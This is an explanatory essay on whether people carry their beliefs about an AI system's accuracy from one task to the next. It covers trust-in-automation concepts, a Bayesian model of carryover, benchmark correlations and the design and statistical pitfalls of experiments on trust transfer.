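# Whether people reset their beliefs about an AI when they move to a new task

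## The question and the terms it uses

People who work with a machine form an expectation of how well it will perform, and they revise that expectation as they watch it. Psychologists and engineers have studied this for decades in pilots, plant operators and drivers, mostly under the name "trust in automation". Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, complicate this because one system can correct essays, plan holidays and answer questions about photographs, and it may do some of these well and others badly. The question is whether a person who moves from one task to the next estimates the AI's accuracy afresh or keeps the old estimate.

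Suppose a user asks an AI to check ten sentences for grammatical errors. Beforehand, she gives it a 70 per cent chance of judging a sentence correctly. It gets seven of the ten wrong, and she lowers her estimate to 50 per cent. She then asks the same AI to plan a weekend in Lisbon. Without the grammar task, she would have given it a 65 per cent chance of producing a workable plan. She has reset if she gives it 65 per cent now. An estimate of 55 per cent would show carryover, because the grammar mistakes would have taken ten points off her estimate for a task the AI has not yet attempted.

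The 70 is her *prior* for grammar, the estimate she reports before seeing the AI perform. The 50 is her *posterior*, the estimate she reports after seeing it. *Carryover* is a change in expectations for a new task caused by what the person saw in an earlier one. A *reset* is the absence of carryover: the prior in the new task does not depend on what she saw before. (The word can mislead. Resetting does not mean going back to 70, or to some neutral 50. It means saying about the trip whatever she would have said anyway.)

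Carryover varies in degree and direction. It would also be carryover if a user reasoned that a system so poor at grammar must have been built for something else, and raised her trip estimate to 70. Carryover isn't necessarily a mistake, since the same software does both jobs and its record on one may be evidence about how well it does the other.

Within the first task, she moved from 70 to 50. Bayes' rule, the probability formula for revising a belief given new evidence, might have required a drop to 40, depending on how firmly she held her first view. Changing a belief in the right direction but by less than Bayes' rule requires is *conservative updating*, and a person can do it whether or not she later resets.

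### Accuracy belief, trust and delegation

Researchers measure how people judge an AI in several ways, and a result for one measure may not hold for another. An *accuracy belief* is a person's estimate, usually from 0 to 100, of how likely the AI is to be right. *Trust* is an attitude, a willingness to depend on a system, and researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate their agreement with statements. *Delegation* is a behaviour in which the person uses the AI's answer instead of answering herself.

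Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, collected all three from the same people. Participants estimated, from 0 to 100, the chance that the AI would get the next item right. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that they trusted the system and could rely on it. For every item, they chose whether to answer it themselves or delegate it to the AI. Delegation excludes what Biswas and colleagues call consultation, in which a person keeps the decision, for example by asking an AI for itinerary ideas and then editing or discarding them.

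*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives the usual account of how belief, trust and behaviour connect. It draws on research into trust between people as well as trust in machines, and borrows a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in that sequence. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also interferes. In one study the review describes, a car navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, where they were more confident in themselves, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

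So the user with the free weekend could give the AI an 85% chance of planning it well, trust it, and still plan the trip herself because she used to live in Lisbon. She could also give it a 40% chance of correcting a Danish letter well, distrust it, and still accept its corrections because her own Danish is worse. Her accuracy belief could even be high without her trust being high, since she might think an AI is nearly always right about hotels but not want it to hold her credit card.

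This last kind of gap makes trust scores hard to interpret. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) separates trust in a system's performance from trust in its morality, meaning whether people see it as well-intentioned and sincere. The researchers point out that a widely used questionnaire combines "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" in a single scale. If a person's score on such a scale falls after she watches an AI fail, she may have lowered her accuracy belief, or she may have come to dislike the system for some other reason.

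People's stated trust in AI can differ from their behaviour in both directions. Everett and colleagues cite much research in which people report trusting an AI system but then do not use it, and newer evidence of people who call AI untrustworthy but follow its moral advice. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that correlated trust in automation with actual dependence on it, and found that the correlation across people was on average quite low. An experiment that finds carryover in trust ratings therefore does not show whether people give the AI less work as a result.

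### Beliefs about a task and beliefs about the system

The user's estimate for the trip may depend on both a *task-specific belief*, about how well the AI does one kind of task, and a *general belief*, about how good the AI is overall, which affects her estimates for every task. Her task-specific belief about trip planning might come from hearing that chatbots recommend restaurants that closed years ago. Seven wrong answers out of ten could change either kind of belief. Her estimate for the trip stays the same if she concludes only that this AI is bad at grammar, but all her estimates fall if she concludes that it is a bad AI. Many people probably do some of both, and the amount of carryover then depends on how much they attribute the wrong answers to the AI's overall ability rather than to its grammar.

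Lee and See's term *functional specificity* covers much of this. It is the degree to which a person's trust distinguishes between the functions, sub-functions and modes of an automated system. With high specificity, her trust in each function reflects what that function can do, while with low specificity she has a single level of trust that reflects the capabilities of the whole system. They also describe *temporal specificity*, the degree to which trust follows moment-to-moment changes in what the automation can do, rather than only long-run changes. This includes the adjustment a person should make when a change in the situation makes the automation more or less capable. Moving from grammar to travel planning seems much like that kind of change, although Lee and See had in mind people running machinery.

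Lee and See's review gives some evidence that trust can be quite specific. In process-control experiments from the 1990s, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar but independent controllers. Lee and See add that how specific trust is depends on the information operators see and on what they are trying to do. The experimental result may not transfer to chatbots, because the operators could watch separate controllers with separate records, while a chatbot user sees the same text box whatever she asks for.

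### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

A second division concerns where trust comes from. Hoff and Bashir, two researchers on automation, proposed a model with dispositional, situational and learned trust. In late 2026, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) drew on this division to study how people scrutinise chatbot answers. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, explain the division with examples from driving.

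*Dispositional trust* is a person's stable tendency to trust automation, whatever the system or task. It varies with age, culture and personality, among other things. *Situational trust* depends on the circumstances of the moment. A driver may trust the car's automation on a dry road but not while overtaking in the rain, and her confidence in her own driving that day also affects her trust. *Learned trust* comes from knowledge and experience of the system. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* defines its two parts: initial learned trust exists before the person uses the system, and dynamic learned trust forms during use.

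Walker and colleagues discuss an experiment that shows learned trust developing. Fifteen drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, read about it in the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. The manual gave them their initial learned trust. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth.

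These categories are harder to apply to an AI with many uses. When the user turns from grammar to the Lisbon trip, she has plenty of experience with the system but none with it as a travel planner. Her dynamic learned trust from the first task may become her initial learned trust for the second, and the question of resetting is more or less whether it does. Walker and colleagues see a related weakness in the model, which they say does not clearly distinguish situational from learned trust, so that researchers use the terms differently or interchangeably. They prefer to separate the expectations a person brings to a system from the calibration that follows as she uses it. They would also measure experience by the range of situations a driver has met, so that someone who has used automated steering only on wide motorway curves is still inexperienced, however far she has driven. By that standard,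 a person who has spent months correcting essays with a chatbot is a beginner when she first asks it for an itinerary.

Dispositional trust can also be mistaken for carryover. Someone who trusts machines in general will tend to give high estimates for both grammar and travel, and a sceptic will give low estimates for both. Across a group of people, the estimates for two tasks will therefore rise and fall together even if nobody carries anything over. Anyone who wants to demonstrate carryover has to rule out this explanation.

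### Levels and changes

Comparing people's ratings of an AI on two tasks does not show whether they reset their beliefs between tasks. A person may expect 80 from an AI on travel and 50 on grammar, watch it fail at grammar, and lower both ratings. Her ratings differed before the failure and still differ after it, even though she carried the failure over to travel. Identical ratings don't show that she carried anything over either, because they may be a coincidence. The invented figures below show four users who have all just watched an AI make grammar mistakes.

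| User | Grammar, before and after the mistakes | Trip, before and after the mistakes | Gap between the two tasks afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, then 30 | 80, then 80 | 50 points | Reset |
| B | 50, then 30 | 80, then 72 | 42 points | Carryover |
| C | 70, then 50 | 50, then 50 | None | Reset |
| D | 70, then 50 | 65, then 50 | None | Carryover |

A researcher who saw only the final ratings would group A with B and C with D. To group them correctly, she needs to know what each user would have said about the trip if they hadn't seen the grammar mistakes. To learn that, she has to ask them beforehand or find comparable people who saw something else.

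Published findings often concern levels of trust. Everett and colleagues argue that "Do people trust AI?" is too broad a question and that researchers should ask which AI, and to do what. They cite a survey of 48,340 people, who were more willing to trust AI in healthcare than generative AI or AI in human resources. These differences between applications do not show whether a bad experience with one would change anyone's view of another.

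A study with a single AI has the same limit. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files, run commands and send messages on the user's behalf. The students rated their trust after each task on a scale from 1 to 5. Trust was lowest, at 3.10, when the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor, and in that task the students most wanted it to ask permission first. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people set their trust per task and not per agent. This is a reasonable conclusion about levels of trust, though a tentative one with 20 students. The low trust in the email task seems to have had less to do with the quality of the email than with the impossibility of unsending it. But all the students did all five tasks, and the researchers didn't make the agent perform worse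 on an earlier task for some of them, so the study can't show whether trust carries over from one task to the next. Even if a botched file search had lowered the students' trust in the agent's scheduling, email could still have had the lowest rating. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, the same people's expectations differed from task to task and also followed the belief they had formed in the task before.

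### Why researchers came to the question late

For most of the field's history, researchers had little reason to ask this question, because automated systems such as autopilots and cruise control each did one job. An experiment on trust in automation could give people one system with one task and still be realistic enough. Biswas and colleagues describe much of the existing literature as taking this approach, and Pochampally and colleagues say that earlier trust research largely examined tools for a single domain. Pak (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, reviewed the leading theoretical models, including those of Lee and See and of Hoff and Bashir, and found that they only hinted at a role for the domain in which people use a technology.

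The usual ways of measuring trust do not show whether people reset their beliefs between tasks. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), most studies measured trust with one questionnaire at the end of the experiment, which cannot show how trust changed. That paper tracked trust from moment to moment as 75 people each completed 40 trials with an automated aid, but every trial used the same picture-recognition task. Records of real chatbot conversations now cover many kinds of tasks, but according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, they preserve what users type next and leave their beliefs largely unobserved. Learning what a user expects of the trip planner after a bad grammar session therefore requires asking her.

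## What a rational user would carry from one task to the next

A user who moves from grammar to trip planning is rational to fully reset her beliefs about an AI only if its record at grammar doesn't help predict how well it will plan a trip. Otherwise, Bayes' rule requires her to carry over some of what she learned, and how much depends on how closely the AI's accuracy on the two tasks is linked.

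### A shared part and a task-specific part

The simplest model treats the AI's accuracy on a task as a sum:

accuracy on the task = the user's expectation for that task + a shared part + a task-specific part

Her expectation can differ between tasks, say 60 per cent for grammar and 75 for travel. The shared part is how many points better or worse the AI is than she expected at everything. The task-specific part is how many points better or worse it is than expected at this task alone. Her best guess beforehand is zero for both, with variance T for the shared part and W for the task-specific part. (A variance is a squared standard deviation, so someone who thinks the AI could easily be 10 points better or worse overall has a T of 100.) The model also assumes that the two parts are independent and that her uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped.

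Suppose first that she watches the AI check thousands of sentences, learns its grammar accuracy exactly, and finds it 20 points below her expectation. This shortfall is the sum of the shared part and the grammar-specific part, which she can't observe separately. Her best guess divides it in proportion to their variances, attributing a fraction T/(T + W) to the shared part. Only the shared part affects travel, so her estimate for the trip should fall by 20 × T/(T + W) points.

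Ten sentences tell her less, because an AI that is right 60 per cent of the time will sometimes get four out of ten, or eight. This sampling noise has variance V, which is roughly p(100 − p)/n for an AI with an expected accuracy of p per cent over n trials. Call the percentage she observed minus her prior the *surprise*. Luck now explains some of it. Her best guess gives the shared part T/(T + W + V) of the surprise, and her prior for the trip should move by that amount. Her posterior for grammar should move further, by (T + W)/(T + W + V) of the surprise, since both parts affect grammar. Dividing the first fraction by the second removes V, so there are two ways to write the same change:

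- change in the new prior = T/(T + W) × change in the belief about the old task
- change in the new prior = T/(T + W + V) × surprise

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) generalizes the second formula to a user who learns from experience where an AI is reliable. The user's estimate for one task moves by the surprise on another, multiplied by the covariance between the two tasks and divided by variance plus noise. Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together, and in the simple model it equals T for every pair of tasks. Gans lets it depend on how similar the user thinks the tasks are. The user may see a prompt with a few changed words as almost the same task, and a different domain as "essentially unrelated". If the covariance is zero, the estimate doesn't move, which is a full reset. If it is negative, the user would raise her estimate for the trip after the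 grammar mistakes.

### A worked example

For example, a user might expect the AI to score 60 per cent on grammar, with a standard deviation of 10 points for the shared part and 15 for the task-specific part. Then T is 100 and W is 225, so the slope of her new prior on her old posterior is 100/325, or about 0.31. Over ten sentences, V is about 60 × 40/10 = 240, so the slope on the surprise is 100/565, or about 0.18.

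The AI gets three of the ten right, which is 30 points below what she expected. Her belief about grammar should fall by about 17 points, to 43, and her prior for the next task should fall by about 5. After a single wrong answer, she should lower that prior by only about 2 points. If she had seen a hundred answers with 30 right, she should lower it by nearly 9, and no amount of further evidence at the same 30 per cent would justify lowering it much more.

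Other starting beliefs give quite different answers. In each row below, the user expected 60 per cent and saw three right out of ten.

| Standard deviation, shared part | Standard deviation, task-specific part | Slope on old posterior | Slope on surprise | Change in the next prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −1.5 points |
| 10 | 15 | 0.31 | 0.18 | −5.3 points |
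| 15 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −9.8 points |
| 15 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.46 | −13.8 points |

The user with the Lisbon trip lowered her belief about grammar from 70 to 50. With a slope of 0.31, she should lower her belief about the trip by about 6 points, from 65 to 59. She would be ignoring some of the evidence if she stayed at 65, and overreacting to it if she dropped to 55.

Conservative updating makes the first slope harder to interpret, because a steep slope can come from learning too little in the first task as well as from carrying too much into the second. Suppose the user in the worked example lowers her belief about grammar by 9 points when she should have lowered it by 17, but takes the correct 5 points off the next task. The slope of her new prior on her old posterior is then about 0.6, twice the rational value, even though her new prior is exactly right.

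### How closely AI scores go together

T and W describe a user's uncertainty, so tests of AI systems can't measure them, but test results do indicate what she could reasonably believe. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Researchers score many models on several benchmarks and check whether the models that do well on one also do well on the others.

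AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) compared 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) on twelve benchmarks, using a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean of 0.79. Zhu also predicted each of four benchmarks of professional and agentic work from the other eleven benchmarks, and a simple average of the eleven explained 77 per cent of the variation. A user has a similar problem when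 she predicts how the AI will do on a task she hasn't seen it do.

Factor analysis, which reduces many scores to a few underlying dimensions, gives similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), which tests creativity, one factor accounted for 81.5 per cent across 83 models and six domains. Epoch AI also combines 41 benchmarks into a single score for general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

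These figures probably overstate how much a user should carry over, because they mix old models with new ones. Almost any two benchmarks will rank a model from 2019 below one from 2025, and this alone produces a high correlation. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separated models by period and compared their scores on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The mean correlation was 0.90 among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 0.43 among four models from September 2024 onwards. With so few models in the later group, the second figure could easily be wrong. When Zhu statistically removed the effect of release date, the leading factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, although the margin of error on that fall includes zero. When Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large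 language model evaluations*, removed the effect of model size from 19 language and reasoning tasks, the mean correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. A good deal of the correlation therefore seems to remain after these adjustments.

Correlations also vary widely between pairs of tasks, which an average doesn't show. Before the adjustment for size, Kearns found a correlation of 0.93 between two tasks that involve recalling attributes from a list, but only 0.11 between a task about sports and a puzzle called Web of lies. A rational user who knew this would carry over most of their beliefs about the AI in the first case and very few in the second. The simple model can't represent this difference because it uses a single T for all pairs.

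Some analyses find that more of a model's performance is specific to the task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) broke down the variation in leaderboard scores for AI agents and found that models differed less in overall performance than in how well they suited particular tasks. It advises developers to choose a model separately for each task. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured how well a model's standing on some safety benchmarks would hold on others, and found a value of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. But this result rests on five models and its margin of error runs from 0 to 0.88, so it suggests only that safety might be an exception.

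How far a user should carry beliefs between tasks also depends on why benchmark scores correlate. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. A single underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or developers may improve many separate abilities at the same time because customers want them all. Both would produce much the same scores. The analysis found one general dimension that accounts for about half the variation, plus a weaker second dimension on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out as good at agentic tasks and less good at vision and mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for separate abilities. If that is right, a user can reasonably carry beliefs between popular tasks, because developers have worked on all of them, but has less reason to carry them to an unusual one.

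### Correlation across models and unevenness within one

Models' scores on two tasks can be highly correlated even if every model is much more accurate at one task than the other. If three models score 20, 30 and 40 per cent on grammar, and 75, 85 and 95 per cent on questions about photographs, the correlation is perfect, yet every model scores 55 percentage points higher on photographs. Correlation depends on how the models compare with one another, so a gap they all share doesn't affect it.

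Real models are uneven in this way, which Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, called "jagged intelligence". *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) measured this unevenness against human performance. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles. The gap was narrower for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which was above average on both, by 2.29 and 0.47. The paper uses these two tasks only to illustrate its method. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a starker contrast, though not necessarily within one model. An AI reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a clock-reading test read analogue clocks correctly 50.1 per cent of the time, against 90.1 per cent for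 people.

Models can also perform unevenly within what looks like a single easy task. The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* describes a software engineer who told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a new Google DeepMind exam that measures how consistently models answer easy questions correctly. The best score was 92.4 per cent.

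Only unevenness that the user can't predict adds to W and reduces what she should carry over. If she already knows that an AI is bad at clocks, her expectations include the gap between clocks and mathematics, so the gap adds nothing to W. If the AI does even worse at clocks than she expected, that is still evidence that it is a weaker system than she thought.

She also can't simply use a published correlation as her slope. If scores on two tasks are equally spread out, their correlation across a group of models equals T/(T + W), which is the slope for a user who has no idea which model in the group she is using. Suppose overall ability has a standard deviation of 25 points across models of all ages, and the task-specific standard deviation is 15. The slope is then 625/850, or 0.74, close to the median that Epoch AI found. A user who knows she has one of the current leading models faces a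 much narrower range of overall ability. If the overall standard deviation among those models is 10 points, her slope is 0.31, although the task-specific part hasn't changed. The published correlations of 0.7 or 0.8 therefore suit someone who knows almost nothing about the AI she is using.

How much a user should revise her estimate also depends on how widely models' scores vary on the second task. If every model she might be using gets between 95 and 99 per cent of that task right, a failure at grammar should lower her estimate for it by at most a few points, however high the correlation between the two tasks.

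### Whether zero is the right benchmark

Biswas and colleagues treat a slope of zero as rational because AI performance varies between tasks and the tasks in their experiment are unrelated. This view has some merit, since people who know that AI is jagged should have a large W, which lowers the slope. A later version of Gans's paper, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, makes the related point that organisations may choose a system that is reliable on average and find that it fails on the tasks they use it for most.

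The more experience a user has with an AI, the less she should carry from one task to the next. T measures how unsure she is about the AI's overall ability, and it falls as she sees the AI do more things. In the worked example, ten trials on each of ten different tasks would reduce T from 100 to about 32, and the slope on the old posterior from 0.31 to 0.12. Someone who has used the same chatbot every day for a year would learn little about its overall ability from ten sentences, so she should more or less reset her beliefs when she moves to a new task.

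But a slope of exactly zero requires a T of exactly zero, and a person who has just met an unfamiliar assistant can hardly be that certain. She may not know which model it runs on or how old that model is. Scores can vary a great deal between tasks and still correlate, so variation alone doesn't show that T is zero. "Unrelated" is also ambiguous, because tasks on different subjects can require the same ability. An AI that misreads instructions, for example, will do badly at both grammar and holidays. Biswas and colleagues scripted the AI's accuracy separately for each task, so there was no common ability behind the answers. But participants had no obvious reason to assume this, and whether a belief is rational depends on what the person holding it could know.

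Resetting when T is above zero also has a downside. Gans shows that if a user treats distant tasks as unrelated to the ones she knows, she doesn't benefit from improvements in the distant tasks until she tries them. Suppose she has been avoiding the AI for travel because of a low prior, and then finds it far better at grammar than she expected. If she resets, she will keep avoiding it for travel.

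So carryover alone does not prove that people are irrational. Biswas and colleagues estimated a slope of 0.296 from the old posterior to the new prior, almost the same as the 0.31 in the worked example. The match doesn't show that their participants were rational either, because the example's standard deviations are only illustrative and other plausible ones give slopes of 0.10 or 0.50. To show that someone carries over too much, a researcher would need to know how strongly that person thinks the tasks are linked. The researcher could ask her, before she sees any answers, what she would expect of the trip planner if the AI got only three of ten sentences right.

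## How experiments separate beliefs about a task from beliefs about a system

Experiments that test for carryover compare a person's expectations for a new task either with their own earlier rating or with ratings from people who saw the AI perform differently. Each of the four main designs fails to rule out different explanations.

### One AI through several tasks

In the most direct design, each participant does several tasks with one AI and reports a prior belief about the AI at the start of each task, before getting any feedback on it. Biswas and colleagues used this design with 240 people, who did ten items each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about photographs. The script made the AI right 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the time respectively. The researchers randomly assigned people to the six possible task orders, so each task came first, second and third equally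 often.

Varying the task order makes it possible to test whether one task affects people's beliefs about the next. About 80 people did the travel task second. Half of them had just watched the AI get 30 per cent of the grammar items right, and the other half had watched it get 90 per cent of the photograph questions right. If the two halves give different priors for travel, the difference must come from the earlier task or from chance.

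The third task is less informative. The participants who do the travel task last have all done the grammar and photograph tasks already, and differ only in the order. A participant who gave those two tasks equal weight would report the same prior in either order, however much she carried over. The third task therefore tests only whether the most recent experience has more influence.

The design also ties accuracy to the task. The AI is 30 per cent accurate on grammar for every participant, so if people expect less of it on travel afterwards, the cause could be its wrong answers or something else about checking ten sentences. Biswas and colleagues chose not to shuffle accuracy levels across participants, arguing that a test of carryover has to follow the same person through several levels. That justifies giving each person several tasks, but the accuracy on each task could still differ between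 people. One participant could see grammar at 30 per cent and travel at 90, and another could see the reverse.

### How stable optimism imitates carryover

In their main analysis, Biswas and colleagues estimated how much a person's prior for a new task rises with her posterior for the previous one. This uses more of the data than comparing task orders does, but posteriors, unlike orders, were not randomly assigned, so the estimate may also reflect other differences between people.

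Suppose that nobody carries anything over. People do differ in how optimistic they are about AI, and this raises or lowers every estimate they give, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Everything else that affects an estimate has a standard deviation of 18 points and has nothing in common between the old posterior and the new prior. The variance of each estimate is then 144 + 324 = 468, and the two estimates share only the 144 that comes from optimism. The slope of the new prior on the old posterior is the shared variance divided by the total:

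144/468 = 0.31

A participant whose posterior for grammar is 10 points above average will therefore give a prior for travel about 3 points above average. Her high posterior is a sign that she is an optimist, and optimists also expect more of the AI on travel. If the AI had done worse at grammar, her posterior for grammar would have been lower, but her prior for travel would have been the same.

The rational user in the earlier worked example also had a slope of 0.31, because she thought the AI's accuracy on one task was linked to its accuracy on others. So the same slope can come from people who carry over as much as they should or from people who carry over nothing.

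Psychologists have the same problem with surveys that question the same people repeatedly. A common method, the cross-lagged panel model, tests whether one variable predicts later changes in another. *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* used simulations to show that stable differences between people can produce spurious effects in the model. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* applied the model to randomly chosen pairs of moderately correlated variables from a large survey and found a significant "causal" effect in 98 per cent of them.

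One response is to measure optimism and control for it. Biswas and colleagues added AI literacy and need for cognition (how much a person enjoys thinking) to their analysis of carryover. They also measured people's general tendency to trust automation, which is closer to optimism about AI, but left it out of that analysis. Including it would have removed only part of the problem, because a short questionnaire measures optimism imperfectly.

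### Three corrections compared

A *random-intercept* model gives each person their own baseline to account for differences in optimism. It assumes that these baselines are unrelated to the predictor, but the predictor here is the person's posterior from the old task, which is higher for optimists. The model therefore attributes some of the effect of optimism to the posterior and overestimates carryover. More elaborate versions also give each person a stable level of the predictor. According to *A comparison of different approaches for estimating cross-lagged effects* (2022), such models rely on assumptions about the form of the relationships to remove unmeasured stable differences between people.

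*Person fixed effects* compare each person only with herself by subtracting her average from each of her reports. This removes optimism, whether or not it is related to the posterior. The method underestimates carryover when each person does only a few tasks.

The analysis uses a person's posterior for each task to predict her prior for the next, so someone who does three tasks supplies two priors, for the second and third tasks. If she happens to give an unusually high prior for the second task, some of it remains in her posterior for that task, because people update conservatively. That posterior is the predictor of her third prior. Relative to her own averages, her second prior is high and its predictor is low, while her third prior is low and its predictor is high. The analysis therefore finds a negative relationship between priors and their predictors, even though she carried nothing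 over from one task to the next.

Economists call this Nickell bias. *Estimation and exclusion restrictions in clustered linear models* (2025) traces it to the subtraction, which mixes observations from different periods. *Nickell Bias in Panel Local Projection* (2023) points out that the bias can arise even when the previous period's outcome isn't one of the predictors. Its size is roughly proportional to one over the number of periods, so it would be small for someone who did thirty tasks but is large for someone who does three. *xtlp* (2026), which presents software for economic forecasting, offers a correction that compares the estimate from the full record with estimates from each half of it. The correction can't work with two priors per person, because each half holds a single observation.

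The third remedy is to compare people by the accuracy they were randomly assigned to see, rather than by their posteriors. Optimists are equally likely to be in any group, so their optimism adds noise but no bias. Suppose one group sees 30 per cent accuracy on the first task and another sees 90 per cent, and their average posteriors then differ by 30 points and their average priors for the second task by 9. The effect on the second prior is 9/60 = 0.15 points per point of accuracy, or 9/30 = 0.30 points per point of posterior. The researcher must not hold the posterior constant in this comparison, because accuracy affects the second prior largely by changing what people believe about the first task.

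The table extends the optimism example to people who do three tasks. It assumes that half of any unusual prior remains in the posterior for the same task, and that the sample is large enough to ignore chance.

| Analysis | Estimated slope if nobody carries anything over | Estimated slope if the true value is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Random intercepts | 0.28 | 0.51 |
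| Person fixed effects | −0.25 | 0.03 |
| Randomised accuracy, per point of posterior | 0 | 0.30 |

Random intercepts barely help here, because two priors per person are too few to estimate that person's baseline well. A fixed-effects estimate near zero isn't evidence of resetting, since a true carryover of 0.30 would also produce an estimate near zero. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, and the downward bias is smaller if less of the prior survives. A researcher who has randomised the AI's accuracy can avoid both biased estimates.

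### Ratings before and after a demonstration

In another design, people rate their trust in a system to do tasks they haven't seen it do, watch it attempt a different task, and then give the same ratings again. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, used this design with 32 people in two experiments, one with a household robot and one with a simulated self-driving car. In each experiment, participants were randomly assigned to see two successes or two failures. Before and after, they rated on a seven-point scale how much they trusted the robot to do three other tasks. One was of the same type and difficulty as the demonstrated tasks, one differed only in difficulty, and one differed only in type. A separate questionnaire measured their general trust in the robot.

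Stable optimism is much less of a problem here because it affects the before and after ratings alike, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Asking about several untested tasks also shows whether an effect is limited to similar tasks. But each experiment had only two demonstrations, so the design can't show how beliefs develop with longer use. The experiments also measured what people said rather than what they delegated.

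Another difficulty is that Soh and colleagues measured trust change as the size of the difference between the two ratings, ignoring its direction. If a quarter of participants raised their rating by a point at random and another quarter lowered theirs by a point, the average change would be 0.5 even though average trust stayed the same. An average above zero is therefore weak evidence of carryover. Comparing similar with dissimilar tasks is safer, because random changes should affect both about equally.

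People asked for the same rating twice within minutes may guess that the researcher expects it to change, or may repeat their first answer to seem consistent. *Trust Transfer in Robots between Task Environments* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, 2024) avoided this by asking for ratings only once. Participants met a working robot, a faulty robot or no robot on a virtual spaceship. All of them then rated the robot on new tasks in a virtual warehouse.

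Asking each person only once requires many more people, because differences in optimism no longer cancel out. The three groups had 25, 26 and 29 members. With the standard deviations in the optimism example, a difference of 5 points between two groups of 25 would be smaller than its standard error of 6. Detecting that difference four times out of five would take nearly 300 people per group. The faulty robot was also only mildly faulty, because it corrected the mistakes it made during the tutorial. A null result from this experiment could therefore mean that people reset their beliefs, that the groups were too small, or that the faults were too minor.

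### Two kinds of question with failures in one

A third design makes the AI fail at only one of two kinds of question. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, mixed trivia with mathematics and had a simulated AI give confident wrong answers to one type. For each question, participants saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on their judgement. The researchers compared bets before and after the failures, separately for each type. They ran the experiment both with the AI failing at trivia and with it failing at mathematics, so accuracy wasn't tied to the subject.

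Betting gives people a reason to answer carefully, and comparing each person with themselves again removes stable differences between people. Because the questions alternate, fatigue should affect both types about equally. But fatigue, or caution after losing money, could lower bets on both types and be mistaken for carryover. To separate these effects from carryover, the experiment needs a comparison group that sees the same mixture of questions without the failures.

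The bets also measure beliefs about the AI's accuracy only indirectly, because people bet on their own verdict, not on the AI. Someone who is certain that an answer is wrong should bet the full 10 cents on that. A smaller bet shows that she has become less sure of her verdict, which isn't quite the same as expecting the AI to be wrong more often.

Participants may also bet less because they distrust the AI's stated confidence. After seeing it give wrong answers with 70 to 100 per cent confidence, a participant could reasonably bet less on both kinds of question, since the confidence figure appears with both, while still thinking the AI is as good at trivia as before. The design measures how people revise beliefs about a type of question they may already have seen, rather than the prior they form for a task that is new to them.

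### The same history with a different agent

All three designs cannot show whether people have changed their minds about this AI or about AI as a whole. The fourth design gives everyone the same history and then presents the new task with either the same agent or a different one. If people lower their expectations only when the agent stays the same, they have learned something about that agent.

*Multi-device trust transfer* (Okuoka, Enami and colleagues, 2022) used a version of this with 600 people. Everyone watched a video of a self-driving car parking successfully, and rated a different vehicle or a drone before and after. In some groups, an animated character appeared to operate the car and then move to the new device. In others, each device had its own character or there was no character. Participants rated separately whether the robot could be trusted and whether the task would succeed,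 which comes close to separating a general belief from a task-specific one.

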